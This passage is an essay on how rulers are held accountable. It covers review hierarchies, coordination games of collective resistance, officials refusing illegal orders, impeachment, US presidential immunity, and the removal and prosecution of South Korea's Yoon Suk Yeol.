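Hurwicz had two further answers that do not rely on the circle alone. The simpler is that some people dislike corruption and have the power, money or standing to stop it. He called them "intervenors", and thought they might be rare but did exist. In his model, an intervenor would never choose to break the law and can influence others. On this reading, Glaucon had assumed that all guardians are intervenors. An intervenor among the three guards could refuse the bribe and perhaps expose the other two. If Hurwicz is right, Kant's first premise is false for at least some people, but they still have to be found and put into office. Hurwicz said that well-functioning societies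 try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

His other answer works without intervenors. Where the supervisors of corrupt officials are elected, voters can remove them, so the supervisors have a selfish reason to do their job. The voters are the top guardians, and the officials at the bottom of the chain police them in turn. Self-interest can also help without an election. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Some unelected judicial officials higher up ran a sting and had the corrupt members arrested, which advanced the officials' own careers and protected them from blame. He did not think self-interest always produces this result, and gave Prohibition as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce effectively.

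### Why more supervisors do not help

*On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak, 2024) models mathematically the question of who must watch whom. It represents an organisation as a set of people joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one person reviews another's performance, and nobody reviews himself. An outside agency that reviews the leader only moves the regress of guardians up a step, since nobody reviews the agency.

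Their first theorem is that if every member of a finite organisation has a reviewer, the chain of review must form a circle somewhere. If you go from any member to his reviewer, then to the reviewer's reviewer, and so on, you never have to stop, because everybody has a reviewer. Since the number of members is limited, you must eventually return to somebody you have already passed. The only alternative, they remark, is to put a perfect being at the top who needs no review, as Denmark's King's Code did.

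A circle of reviewers is not enough to ensure accountability, however. Bendor and Swistak imagine that Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus, and Crassus reviews Caesar. Everyone has a reviewer, but if the three collude, nobody else can call them to account. They define an oligarchy as the smallest group of two or more people who between them review everyone outside the group, directly or through others, while nobody outside reviews them. Hurwicz's three guards would be an oligarchy if they governed a city.

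By the second theorem, an organisation has neither an autocrat nor an oligarchy exactly when every member reviews every other, either directly or through a chain of other people. For example, a police officer can arrest a citizen, the citizen votes for the mayor, the mayor reviews the police chief, and the chief reviews the officer. An election creates many of these links at once. Without elections, a president, a legislature and a supreme court that checked only one another would still be an oligarchy, however well they did it. The theorem therefore supports Madison's ranking of the people as the primary control.

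Bendor and Swistak argue that amateurs review specialists under every form of government, in reply to critics who often fault democracy because its voters are mostly amateurs. A dictator, for example, cannot master virology, naval warfare and banking. They prove that when an organisation has several distinct classes of specialists, only an oligarchy that includes a top specialist from each class can avoid the problem. They mention in passing that the specialists under review may now be AI agents.

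The model leaves out why one person reviews another and whether the review has any effect. An arrow may stand for a monthly appraisal or for a power that nobody has used in a century. The theorems identify the links a constitution needs, but not which will hold when a ruler tests them. Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010) add that elections punish officials who perform badly, while the separation of powers makes it harder for a narrow group to turn the state to its own ends. Voters can punish officials only every few years, so between elections a good deal depends on whether officials in different offices still want to resist one another.

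### When the guards belong to one party

Two guards who belong to the same party may not need a bribe to collude. Madison described a similar problem in *Federalist 50*. He reported that Pennsylvania's Council of Censors had split into two fixed parties, with the same members opposing each other on every question, and that some of its leading members had served in the government they were judging. He cited this as a reason not to rely on such councils, but he did not foresee that national parties would divide Congress in the same way.

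Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made that objection in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). They argued that politicians care much more about their party's success than about the standing of the branch they serve in. Congress would therefore compete with a president of the other party and cooperate with one of its own. If so, the motive Madison relied on is often missing. One party has controlled both Congress and the presidency more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

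The record of investigations fits this well. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that the inquiries into Watergate, intelligence agency abuses in the 1970s, and the arms sales to Iran all took place when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress. It claims that none would have happened otherwise. That claim goes further than the evidence, because Senate Democrats investigated waste in war contracts under Franklin Roosevelt and held critical hearings on the Vietnam War under Lyndon Johnson, both Democrats.

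Money is a harder test, because control of spending is Congress's strongest power and an ambitious legislator should guard it. In 2019 Congress refused President Trump most of the money he wanted for a border wall, and he declared a national emergency so that he could take it from military construction. The Senate voted 59 to 41 to end the emergency. Twelve of its 53 Republicans joined the Democrats, and the other 41 sided with their party's president against the powers of Congress. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required. These votes support Binder's description, in the National Constitution Center's *Revisiting and Restoring Madison’s American Congress*, of lawmakers today as more often "partisans first, legislators second".

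The best reply is that parties are not single actors. *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson, 2023) argues that scholars have focused on conflict between the parties and neglected conflict within them, which also helps keep the branches separate. American parties are unusually open, so people whom the leadership dislikes can win office under the party's name. In 1937 Roosevelt asked for the power to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court. Although his party held more than three-quarters of the seats in the Senate, the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20.

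How widely this reply applies depends on who controls the legislators' careers. Many of the Democrats who defied Roosevelt had their own supporters at home and could survive his displeasure. A legislator who will lose the next primary if the president endorses a rival has much less freedom. Judges with life tenure have more. During Trump's first term, New America doubted that conservative justices would challenge him. In December 2020, however, the Supreme Court refused to hear Texas's suit to overturn his election defeat in four states, and the three justices he had appointed, who no longer needed anything from him, did not dissent.

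Other countries give some of the checking powers to the people who lost the election. Fontana (2010) calls this "government in opposition" and discusses it as a remedy for one-party control in the United States. As Steger observes, an opposition party competes for votes partly by calling out the governing party's abuses, which gives it a motive that pride in office may not supply. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force it to open an inquiry even if the government's majority objects. The committee of inquiry still needs civil servants to hand over the files, however, and their minister may have told them not to. Gardbaum argues more generally, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, that party and electoral systems can fuse powers that a constitution separates, or separate powers that it fuses. For example, a prime minister who depends on three coalition parties may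 face more resistance than a president whose party holds both houses.

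## Rulers need people who can refuse

William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, was the official who held back more than half of the sewage money on Richard Nixon's behalf. Eleven months later, in October 1973, he was deputy attorney general, and Nixon ordered him to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. This time Ruckelshaus refused, and lost his job. The attorney general had already resigned over the same order. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed the prosecutor that evening, but a public outcry led Nixon to accept a new one within two weeks.

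Nobody ranked above Nixon, but he needed somebody below him to sign the letter. This suggests another reply to Kant's second premise, that only a superior can coerce a person. Subordinates and citizens have no authority to give a ruler orders, but he can do very little if enough of them stop carrying out his. Two refusals were not enough to stop Nixon and delayed him by only a few hours. Kant allowed subjects to refuse some demands, but he did not ask when they would.

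### Obedience and opinion

Étienne de La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, asks why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. La Boétie thought they could free themselves without violence, by ceasing to serve him. He found the "mainspring and the secret of domination" in the people who profit from the tyranny, rather than in the tyrant's guards. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in what he takes. Some six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under the six hundred, so the people whose refusal would hurt the tyrant most are also the ones he pays best.

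Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that under every government the governed have force on their side because there are more of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion". Hume meant beliefs about who has a right to rule and whether the government does people any good. In a later essay he observed that most states began in conquest. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, takes him to mean that a government needs only the population's common recognition, not its prior consent.

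People's expectations about what others will do can keep a ruler in power even when most people dislike him. A soldier who despises the president may still obey him if he expects the rest of his regiment to obey and to arrest deserters. He faces a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others act too.

### Why the unharmed group stays quiet

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. In its model, a ruler can survive with the support of either of two groups. He has to back down only if both turn against him, so he will try to wrong one group at a time.

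For example, suppose each of the two groups has 8 in every period, and the ruler can take 3 from one of them. A group that challenges him loses 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds. The challenge succeeds only if both groups take part, and the victim then keeps its 3.

Suppose first that there is only one period, and the ruler robs group A. Group B has 8 if it stays quiet and 7 if it challenges, whatever A does, so it stays quiet. A would give up 1 to save 3, but it can work out that B will not help. Challenging alone would leave A with 4 instead of 5, so A stays quiet too. The ruler keeps what it took, although the groups could have given up 2 between them to save 3.

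B has more to think about if the ruler will still be there next year. Suppose B believes that a joint challenge now will stop the robberies for good, and that otherwise the ruler will rob one group in every later period, choosing each of them half the time. Staying quiet saves B 1 today and costs it 1.5 on average in each later period. Let d be the weight that B gives to the next period compared with this one, so that the period after next counts for d², and so on. The later losses are then worth

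1.5 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = 1.5d / (1 − d).

This is at least 1 when d is 0.4 or more. A group will therefore defend the other if it values next year at least two-fifths as much as this year and expects the other to join in. A ruler who foresees this will leave both groups alone. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing, because the ruler obeys it out of self-interest.

The result is fragile. If B thinks that A has given up, B would lose 1 by challenging and achieve nothing, so there is always another stable outcome in which nobody resists. The ruler can also bribe B. If he passes on 1 of the 3 he takes from A, B has 9 while A is the victim and would lose 2 today by challenging. B can also expect 7 on average in future under the ruler, instead of 6.5. The weight B must put on the future before it will challenge therefore rises from 0.4 to two-thirds. If B is sure that the ruler will only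 ever rob A, it will never challenge, however much it cares about the future, because 9 for ever is better than 8.

Weingast applied the model to England's revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of town governments, and the Tories helped him. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well. Leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to come with an army, many of James's officers went over to him, and James fled. James might have lasted longer if the Tories had gone on believing that only Whigs had anything to fear. In the Bill of Rights of 1689, Parliament listed things a king may not do, such as raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without its consent. The list gave Whigs and Tories the same description of what they would have to resist in future.

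### Students who rob one another

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, the economists Cason and Mui (2012) had 522 students in the United States and Australia play a version of Weingast's game. In each group of three, one student was the leader. If the leader left the others alone, he earned 6 and they earned 8 each. He could also take 6 from one of them. Half of that disappeared, he kept 2, and 1 went to the third student as a bribe. That left the leader with 8, the victim with 2 and the third student with 9. If the other two each paid 1 to challenge him, the leader earned nothing and they were left with 7 each. The instructions used neutral words and did not mention rulers or victims.

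Leaders could also rob both of the others at once. Some tried this in the first ten periods, and the two victims defeated them 69 percent of the time. Leaders soon learned to divide and conquer, and more than 95 percent of later robberies took that form.

The experiment varied how long the same three students stayed together, and whether the two followers could privately tell each other if they meant to challenge. These messages were not binding. The table shows how often leaders robbed somebody, leaving out the first twenty periods.

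| Grouping | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every period | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same partners for a random time, eight periods on average | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Same partners for eight periods | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Same partners for fifty periods | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Keeping the same partners helped much less on its own than Weingast's reasoning might suggest. Cason and Mui argue that this is because repetition also helps the leader, who can remember which favoured student resisted him and make that student the next victim. In one set of games that leaders came to dominate, nine began with the favoured student resisting alone, and in eight of those the leader switched to robbing that student. When the experimenters shuffled the followers' labels every period, so the leader could not tell who had resisted, favoured students challenged him 30 percent of the time instead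 of 13 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 percent.

Messages helped mainly when they came from the favoured student, because everybody could already guess that the victim wanted to resist. Joint resistance followed between 48 and 70 percent of the time when both the victim and the favoured student had announced that they would resist, but at most 4 percent of the time when the favoured student had not. The leader's inability to read the messages also mattered. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), leaders who could read the messages used them to choose their victims.

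All these messages stated only whether the sender intended to challenge. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, let the followers write whatever they liked. Joint resistance rose to 58 percent, from 15 percent in groups that could send only the simpler messages. Most of the increase came from the freedom to write in their own words, and less from having several chances to state an intention. The favoured students still proposed giving in more often than the victims did.

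These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a real country. In one version of the game, a student lost about ten American cents for a failed challenge, whereas someone who fails in challenging a dictator can be killed. Each student also had to coordinate with only one other. With fixed partners and no messages, leaders committed robbery in anywhere from 41 to 99 percent of periods, depending on the session. The comparisons are more useful. Followers resisted more when they could talk privately and when the leader could not single them out, and real rulers work to prevent both. Cason and Mui mention a 2012 Chinese rule that required people to prove their real names before posting on microblogs.

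### Officials who may outlast the ruler

Citizens can be slow to organise, but a ruler needs his police and soldiers every day. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models the incentives of such officials. Those who carry out an illegal order may face prison or dismissal, but usually only after the ruler has lost power. Whether he loses power depends partly on how hard they work for him. Officials can therefore restrain a ruler even when nobody is protesting.

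A simplified version with invented numbers needs only a little algebra. Each official chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. Effort brings him credit, but it also becomes more tiring the more he does, so his payoff from a lawful order is

e − e²/2.

This is highest when e is 1, so officials put full effort into lawful orders. If the order is illegal, the official also expects a penalty of

(1 − E)² × 6.25 × e²/2,

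where E is the average effort of all the officials. The first part, (1 − E)², is the chance that the ruler falls. It is zero if everybody works flat out, and 64 percent if average effort is only 0.2. The rest is what the official can expect to suffer if the ruler does fall, and it grows with how much he did for him.

There are so many officials that none of them can affect E alone. Each takes it as given and stops working harder when the gain from a little more effort, 1 − e, no longer exceeds the extra penalty, 6.25(1 − E)²e. His best effort is therefore

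e = 1 / (1 + 6.25(1 − E)²).

Since the officials are all alike, they all choose the same effort, so e equals E. Replacing e with E gives 1 − E = 6.25E(1 − E)². One solution is E = 1. If E is less than 1, dividing both sides by 1 − E gives E(1 − E) = 0.16, so E is 0.2 or 0.8.

If all the other officials work at full effort, the ruler is safe, no penalty will ever come, and each official may as well obey. If the others work at an effort level of 0.2, the ruler will probably fall, and an official would be foolish to work hard for him. The two cases differ only in what the officials expect of one another, since the officials, the law and the penalties are the same in both.

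An average effort of 0.8 is a tipping point. If the average slips to 0.7, each official's best response is 0.64, and effort keeps falling until it reaches 0.2. If it rises to 0.9, the best response is 0.94, and effort climbs to 1.

Now suppose that the ruler gets 1 × E from a lawful policy and 2 × E from an illegal one. He would always prefer the illegal policy if his officials worked equally hard on both. Officials put full effort (E = 1) into a lawful policy, which gives him 1. If they hold back on an illegal one and put in only 0.2, he gets 0.4 from it and so keeps the law. If they put full effort into it, he gets 2 and so breaks the law.

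If the penalty figure falls from 6.25 to below 4, perhaps because the ruler can credibly promise pardons, the two lower solutions vanish and officials always obey. Raising it never removes the full-effort solution, because officials who are certain that the ruler will survive do not care how severe the penalty would be. But a higher penalty does make their obedience easier to disrupt. At 25, obedience would break down if average effort fell below about 0.96.

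Dragu and Polborn reach a similar conclusion with an example in which policies lie on a scale and everything above a certain point is illegal. If officials are inclined to work hard on illegal orders, fear of penalties keeps the ruler within the law only when he wants to exceed the limit by about 0.12 or less. If they are inclined to put in little effort, he stays within the law even when he wants to exceed the limit by 1.4. Most of the restraint in this example comes from how officials coordinate, though without some fear of penalties they would have no reason to hold back effort.

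The model also allows for a ruler who breaks the law a little. Suppose the legal limit is 1.8, the ruler would like to go to 3, and his officials will work hard on anything up to 2 but balk beyond it. He does best by going to exactly 2. His officials still restrain him, but at 2 rather than at the legal limit of 1.8.

### What a written law can add

If the same officials might either obey or stall, something has to determine which they expect of one another. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people often coordinate by choosing the option that stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. For example, two friends who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main station without having arranged it.

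The economist Kaushik Basu applied this idea to law in 2000. He argued, as summarised in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014), that a law gives the officials who enforce it a focal point. A statute adds nothing to anyone's physical power, but if each officer expects the others to punish what it forbids, he has reason to do so too, and everybody else then has reason to obey.

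The same reasoning can apply to orders from the top. Suppose a well-known law forbids the police to fire on peaceful crowds, and a minister tells them to fire. Each officer knows that the order is illegal and that his colleagues know it too. He can guess that they will hesitate, which makes it safer for him to hesitate. Dragu and Polborn stress that the law has to be common knowledge in this sense, since an officer who has read the constitution on his own learns nothing about what his colleagues will do. This is a practical reason for teaching such rules to whole units together. Dragu and Polborn also cite official guidance in New Zealand that tells public servants to reject unlawful instructions from a minister.

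Madison was right that parchment barriers do not enforce themselves, but on this view written law can still make it easier for people who are already uneasy to act at the same time. How much easier is hard to know, because armies spend years training soldiers to follow orders, and a soldier who hears one may expect his neighbour to obey it before either thinks of the constitution. Hadfield and Weingast also object that Basu's account assumes centralised enforcement, so it cannot explain how a country without a working legal order might get one.

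### Why a ruler might want to be removable

The ruler described so far tolerates his dependence on others because he has no choice. Myerson gives a reason why an ambitious leader might want his supporters to be able to remove him from power.

A leader needs captains to fight for him, and they will fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards. Once he has won, he will be tempted to keep the money. In Myerson's example, an island yields 90 a year, a challenger turns up every five years on average, and each battle costs every captain 5. (Myerson doesn't specify the unit of time; years are used here for clarity.) When leaders compete for power, each ends up with 30 captains and promises each of them 2.5 a year, so the winner pays out 75 a year and keeps 15.

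Keeping that promise is worth 100 to him in total, once he allows for future battles and his preference for getting money sooner. Suppose his captains can punish cheating only by staying at home when the next challenger arrives. Until then he can keep the whole 90 a year, which is worth 360, so he will cheat them. They can foresee this, so they never fight for him. But if cheated captains can depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating and they can trust him. A leader who cannot be trusted with absolute power therefore has a reason to give it up, because otherwise he will never gain power.

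The captains also have to find out when the ruler cheats one of them. Myerson thinks this is one purpose of a royal court. He defines an absolute ruler as one who deals with each supporter separately, so that none of them knows how the others are treated. At court the supporters meet regularly, so they can tell that something has gone wrong when even one of them is missing. The students in Cason and Mui's experiments needed private messages for much the same reason.

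This is an exception to Kant's second premise, since the captains rank below the leader and can still remove him. But they protect only themselves, because the bargain in Myerson's model is between a leader and his active supporters, and he can keep it while robbing everybody else. La Boétie's five or six favourites were in this position. Supporters who might turn against a ruler also need him. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, observes that elites want to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves.

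### What soldiers have done

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, crowds in several countries demanded that their rulers step down. As Dragu and Polborn note, soldiers in Tunisia and Egypt did not use force against the crowds, and both presidents lost power. In Bahrain and Syria soldiers did use force, and the rulers stayed. Refusal has also stopped attempts to seize power. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Commanders of the special forces unit Alpha declined to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Some of the South Korean soldiers whom their president sent to parliament in December 2024 were also deliberately slow to carry out their orders.

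*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupying powers. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

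This fits the models, but it does not show how many rulers fell *because* soldiers refused. Soldiers also desert a ruler because they can see that he is losing. In the officials' model, desertion makes a ruler more likely to lose, and the prospect of his losing causes more desertion, so we should expect to find the two together whichever came first. The dataset also consists of large campaigns that historians noticed, so it cannot include orders that rulers never gave because they expected their officers to refuse. Refusal may have done the most good in those cases.

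### How rulers get round refusal

Nixon kept asking until he found somebody who would do as he asked. A ruler with more time can dismiss doubtful officials in advance and promote people whose fate depends on his. Dragu and Polborn give the example of relatives and members of the ruler's ethnic group. Such people expect to suffer if the regime falls, whatever they did for it, so they gain nothing by stalling. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi kept the regular army weak, built up a private force and gave his family important posts. In Syria in 2011, many officers in the most important units belonged to President Assad's Alawite minority, and many of them believed that they and their families would not be safe without him.

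The ruler does not have to replace everyone. Each loyalist who works at full effort makes the ruler more likely to survive, so the remaining officials expect a lower penalty and have less reason to hold back. He would need even fewer willing people if machines could do part of the work.

Penalties can also turn ordinary officials into loyalists. An official whose crimes would already bring life in prison has every reason to fight to the end. Dragu and Polborn suggest that a new government might therefore concentrate on crimes committed late in the old regime, so that officials who did wrong early on still have something to gain by stopping. They admit that the timing is difficult. Officials may hope to hold on until they are safe if their crimes stop being punishable too soon, but if that happens too late, they again have nothing to gain by stopping.

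Other tactics control information. If a ruler can keep an illegal policy secret permanently, nobody will ever punish the officials who carried it out. He can also do as many dictators have and create several forces that report to him separately and spy on one another, so that an officer who is considering refusing is afraid to ask whether others are too. This prevents the private communication that made so much difference in the laboratory.

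Perhaps the most awkward case is an order that looks lawful. Many nineteenth-century Latin American constitutions let the executive take "the necessary measures" against internal threats, and governments often used such clauses to put down peaceful dissent. A soldier given an order under such a clause could not be sure it was illegal, and had even less reason to think the man next to him would refuse. Legal advice can have the same effect. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, which makes him feel that he is drowning. The Obama administration withdrew the advice in 2009 but announced that it would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on it in good faith. This may have been fair to the interrogators, but it also showed other officials that a memorandum from the right office can remove most of the risk of obeying.

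Subordinates sometimes make the opposite mistake and refuse orders that a government has every right to give. In March 1914 the British government was about to grant Ireland self-rule, which many Protestants in the northern province of Ulster had sworn to resist by force. Nearly sixty cavalry officers stationed at the Curragh, a camp near Dublin, said they would rather be dismissed than take part in operations against Ulster. The war minister assured them in writing that the government would not use the army to crush political opposition to self-rule. The cabinet later disowned the assurance and he resigned, but ministers now knew that they could not count on the army in Ulster. The officers had used the same power to refuse that stopped the Moscow coup, but against an elected government that was carrying out its programme through Parliament.

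## Impeachment, prosecution and immunity

Officials can block a ruler's order by refusing to carry it out, but he stays in office and can look for someone more willing. Most constitutions therefore include a way to act against the ruler himself. In 2017, nine in ten countries with a presidential or semi-presidential system had written rules for removing the president before the term ended.

Impeachment can remove a ruler from power, while criminal prosecution can send him to prison. Kant thought a legislature should be able to depose a governor but not punish him. Under the United States Constitution, the Senate can likewise remove a president and bar him from future office, but only an ordinary court can imprison him.

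Impeaching or prosecuting a ruler takes four things. Somebody has to be willing to bring a charge, and in a prosecution that may be a lawyer whom the ruler can dismiss. The accusers need evidence, and the ruler's own staff control much of it. Enough legislators, judges or jurors have to vote against the ruler. Finally, somebody has to enforce the result, even if the ruler still has armed guards. Constitutional drafters tend to write least about this last step. They provide for the office to become vacant and assume that everyone will act accordingly.

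### The American record

The House of Representatives can impeach a president by a simple majority, but the Senate can convict him only by two-thirds of the members present. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can acquit him. The House has impeached presidents four times, and the Senate has never convicted one. It came closest in 1868, when Andrew Johnson was acquitted by one vote. Bill Clinton's acquittal in 1999 was never in much doubt. At Donald Trump's first trial, in 2020, at most 48 senators voted to convict. At his second, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, seven Republicans joined the Democrats and the Senate voted 57 to 43 for conviction, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Boasts He Has 'Become Very Good' at Beating Impeachment* (2026).

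Richard Nixon is the only president whom impeachment has driven from office. He resigned in August 1974, before the full House had voted, because leading Republicans told him that far fewer than the 34 senators he needed to avoid conviction would support him. By 2020 the Senate had convicted eight officials, all of them judges, who do not command anyone and whose removal does not lose a party an election.

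The threshold in the Senate also affects whether the House brings charges. The House rejected two attempts to impeach Trump during 2025, and 128 Democrats helped to block the first, according to ABC News' *Democrats grapple with ‘rising clamor’ for Trump impeachment ahead of midterms* (2026). By September 2026 Democratic support for impeachment had grown, and Common Dreams' *'Impeach Trump Again'* reports that 147 House Democrats voted to advance another set of charges. In November the Democrats won both chambers, with about 248 House seats according to an estimate in IBTimes UK's *Is Trump Getting Impeached?*. From 3 January 2027 they will be able to impeach him without Republican votes.

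Democrats may not impeach Trump a third time. UA.News' *US Democrats divided over third Trump impeachment* puts the party at 56 senators, so a conviction would need at least 11 Republicans. Representative Gregory Meeks opposes an impeachment because he thinks a prosecutor should not indict without expecting to convict. The New Republic's *Top Democrats Say Impeaching Trump Isn’t the Move Right Now* (2026) reports that Jamie Raskin, who led the case against Trump in 2021, told CNN that Trump would welcome another impeachment as a way to rally his supporters. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, thinks the party should try even if the attempt fails. Disorganisation accounts for some of the hesitation. A week after the election, the outgoing House declined to advance an impeachment of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Eleven Democrats missed the vote, and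 NPR's *Hegseth's failed impeachment was a warning to Democrats* (2026) calculates that the effort would have survived if they had attended and no more Republicans had turned up.

### What the Supreme Court made immune

If the Senate will not convict a president, a court might still punish him later. At Trump's 2021 impeachment trial, his lawyers told senators that the courts could try him like anybody else now that he had left office. In 2023 a federal grand jury indicted him for conspiring to overturn the 2020 election. His lawyers then argued that no court could try him, partly because the Senate had not convicted him first.

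In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024), the justices rejected that argument but gave former presidents a broad immunity of a different kind. Six of the nine sorted a president's acts into three groups:

| Kind of act | Example | Immunity from prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Use of powers that belong to the president alone | Pardoning someone, dismissing an attorney general | Absolute |
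| Other official acts | Pressing the vice president about his official duties | Presumed, unless prosecutors show that a trial would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch |
| Private acts | Some of what he does as a candidate | None |

Two further rules extend the protection. Courts may not ask about the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors who try a former president for a private crime may not use testimony or private records about his immune acts as evidence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with most of the decision, rejected the second rule. She argued that in a bribery case, for example, the jury may need to hear about the official act the bribe was meant to buy. The majority replied that prosecutors could still point to the public record of the act.

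The ruling made Trump absolutely immune from prosecution for his talks with Justice Department officials, whom he had allegedly pressed to open sham investigations into election fraud. He was presumptively immune for pressuring the vice president. The Court left most of the other allegations to a lower court.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued mainly that a president who fears prison will become "unduly cautious" and avoid decisions the country needs, and that without immunity each new president could have his predecessor prosecuted. Roberts pointed out that one of the statutes in Trump's case covers almost any conspiracy to obstruct the work of government, and that critics accuse nearly every president of failing to enforce some law.

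Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the Constitution gives members of Congress a narrow immunity but does not mention one for presidents. It also provides that an official convicted by the Senate can still be indicted, which would be odd if his official acts could not be crimes. President Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon in 1974 because both men assumed that Nixon could face trial. Sotomayor thought the new rule would protect a president who took a bribe for a pardon or organised a military coup to stay in power. Roberts called such examples fear-mongering about extreme hypotheticals, though he did not say that prosecutors could bring those cases. A law review article, *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), supports Sotomayor on the Constitution's text, history and structure.

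History gives little support to Roberts's worry about caution. Earlier presidents had no reason to think they were immune, and few historians describe them as timid. His worry about revenge is more serious, but the ruling only partly addresses it. It protects former presidents but not the people who worked for them, so a vengeful president can still have his predecessor's staff prosecuted. The ruling also means that a president can offer his own staff pardons for federal crimes with little risk to himself.

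Armitage (2026), in *Roberts Didn’t Rule a President Is Above the Law*, notes that prosecutors themselves later dropped two of the criminal cases against Trump. The special counsel dropped the federal election case after Trump won the 2024 election, because Justice Department policy bars prosecuting a sitting president. A Georgia prosecutor dropped a similar state case a year later. Trump's New York conviction for falsifying business records remained, but the judge gave him no punishment. On 23 November 2026 a federal appeals court revived his attempt to move that case to federal court, where he could argue that the immunity ruling requires judges to throw it out (KSL, *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path*).

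### How often presidents fall

Other countries try to remove their presidents fairly often but seldom succeed. Between 1990 and 2018, legislators in 61 countries made at least 210 proposals to remove a head of state, aimed at 128 people. Ten presidents lost office through impeachment, and nine more left before the process ended. Few proposals can be a bad sign, as in Russia, where legislators made thirteen in the 1990s and none between Vladimir Putin's arrival in power and 2018.

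When presidents have been removed, their opponents have usually controlled the legislature and also won over some of the president's own party. Presidents know this and try to stop their members from defecting. In 1991 members of Sri Lanka's governing party backed a motion to impeach President Ranasinghe Premadasa. He expelled them from the party, and under the constitution they then lost their seats in parliament.

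Prosecution of former leaders has become more common. Ellen Lutz and Caitlin Reiger, in *Prosecuting Heads of State* (2009), counted more than sixty former heads of state or government who had faced charges of serious human rights or financial crimes since 1990. France has convicted two former presidents, Jacques Chirac and Nicolas Sarkozy. South Korea had convicted four before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024.

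### South Korea after the martial law order

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. His military commander issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon needed to prevent a vote. He sent soldiers and police to seal off the building.

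Some members climbed the fence to get in, while their staff piled furniture against the doors. At about one in the morning members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Before dawn, Yoon agreed to lift it.

The soldiers could probably have stopped the vote. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, but his men did not do so. A colonel from another unit testified that he had received a similar order and told his reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly was able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

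Removing Yoon took four more months. Impeachment needed 200 votes in the Assembly, and the opposition had 192. The first motion failed when nearly all of Yoon's party walked out. A week later, on 14 December, 204 members voted to impeach him. Under South Korean law, the vote suspended him at once and passed his powers to the prime minister, whereas an American president keeps his powers throughout his trial.

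The Constitutional Court then had to confirm the removal by at least six votes. Three of its nine seats were empty, so a single dissent could have saved Yoon. The prime minister, as acting president, refused to fill the seats, so the Assembly impeached him too. The next acting president appointed two judges. On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. His opponent Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed in June.

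The criminal case against Yoon began while he was still formally president. South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from criminal charges, except for insurrection and treason. When investigators came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, about two hundred guards and soldiers blocked their way for more than five hours, and the investigators left without him. They returned twelve days later with several thousand police, and most of the guards stood aside. Yoon had been without his legal powers for a month by then, but his guards had kept protecting him until they faced both a court's warrant and a far larger police force. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) notes that he was the country's first sitting president to face arrest and indictment.

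By early December 2026 his three most serious cases stood as follows.

| Charge | First trial | Later rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Using his guards to obstruct his arrest, and related abuses | 5 years | Raised to 7 years in April 2026; final since July |
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Sending drones over North Korea's capital | 30 years | Cut to 23 years on 4 December 2026 |

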